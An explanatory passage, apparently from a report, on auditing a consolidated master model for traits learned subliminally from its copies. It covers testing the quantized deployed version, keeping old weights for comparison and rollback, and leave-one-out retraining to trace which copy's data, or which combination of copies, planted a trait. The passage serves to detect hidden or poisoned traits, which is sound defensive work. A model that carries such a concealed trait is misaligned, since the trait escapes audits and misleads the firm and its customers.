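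The firm should test the exact version it will run. Companies often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) reports that quantization reshapes a preference learned subliminally, so a test of the full-precision master may not apply to the version customers use.

### Keeping the old master

The firm needs the old master's weights for much of this work. STIFLE measures how far each student has changed from them, and liminal training uses them to calculate its penalty. The firm can also restore them if a bad trait appears months later, although that would discard the lessons of every consolidation since they were saved.

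The firm would lose less if it had also kept the copies' training data, labeled by copy. It could then train three trial masters from the old one, leaving out a different copy's data each time, and see which lacked the trait. If the trait came from the customer-service copy alone, only the master trained without that copy's data would lack it. If the trait came from a combination like the one Clarke and colleagues describe, leaving out either of two copies' data could remove it, even though one of those copies had supplied only clean data.
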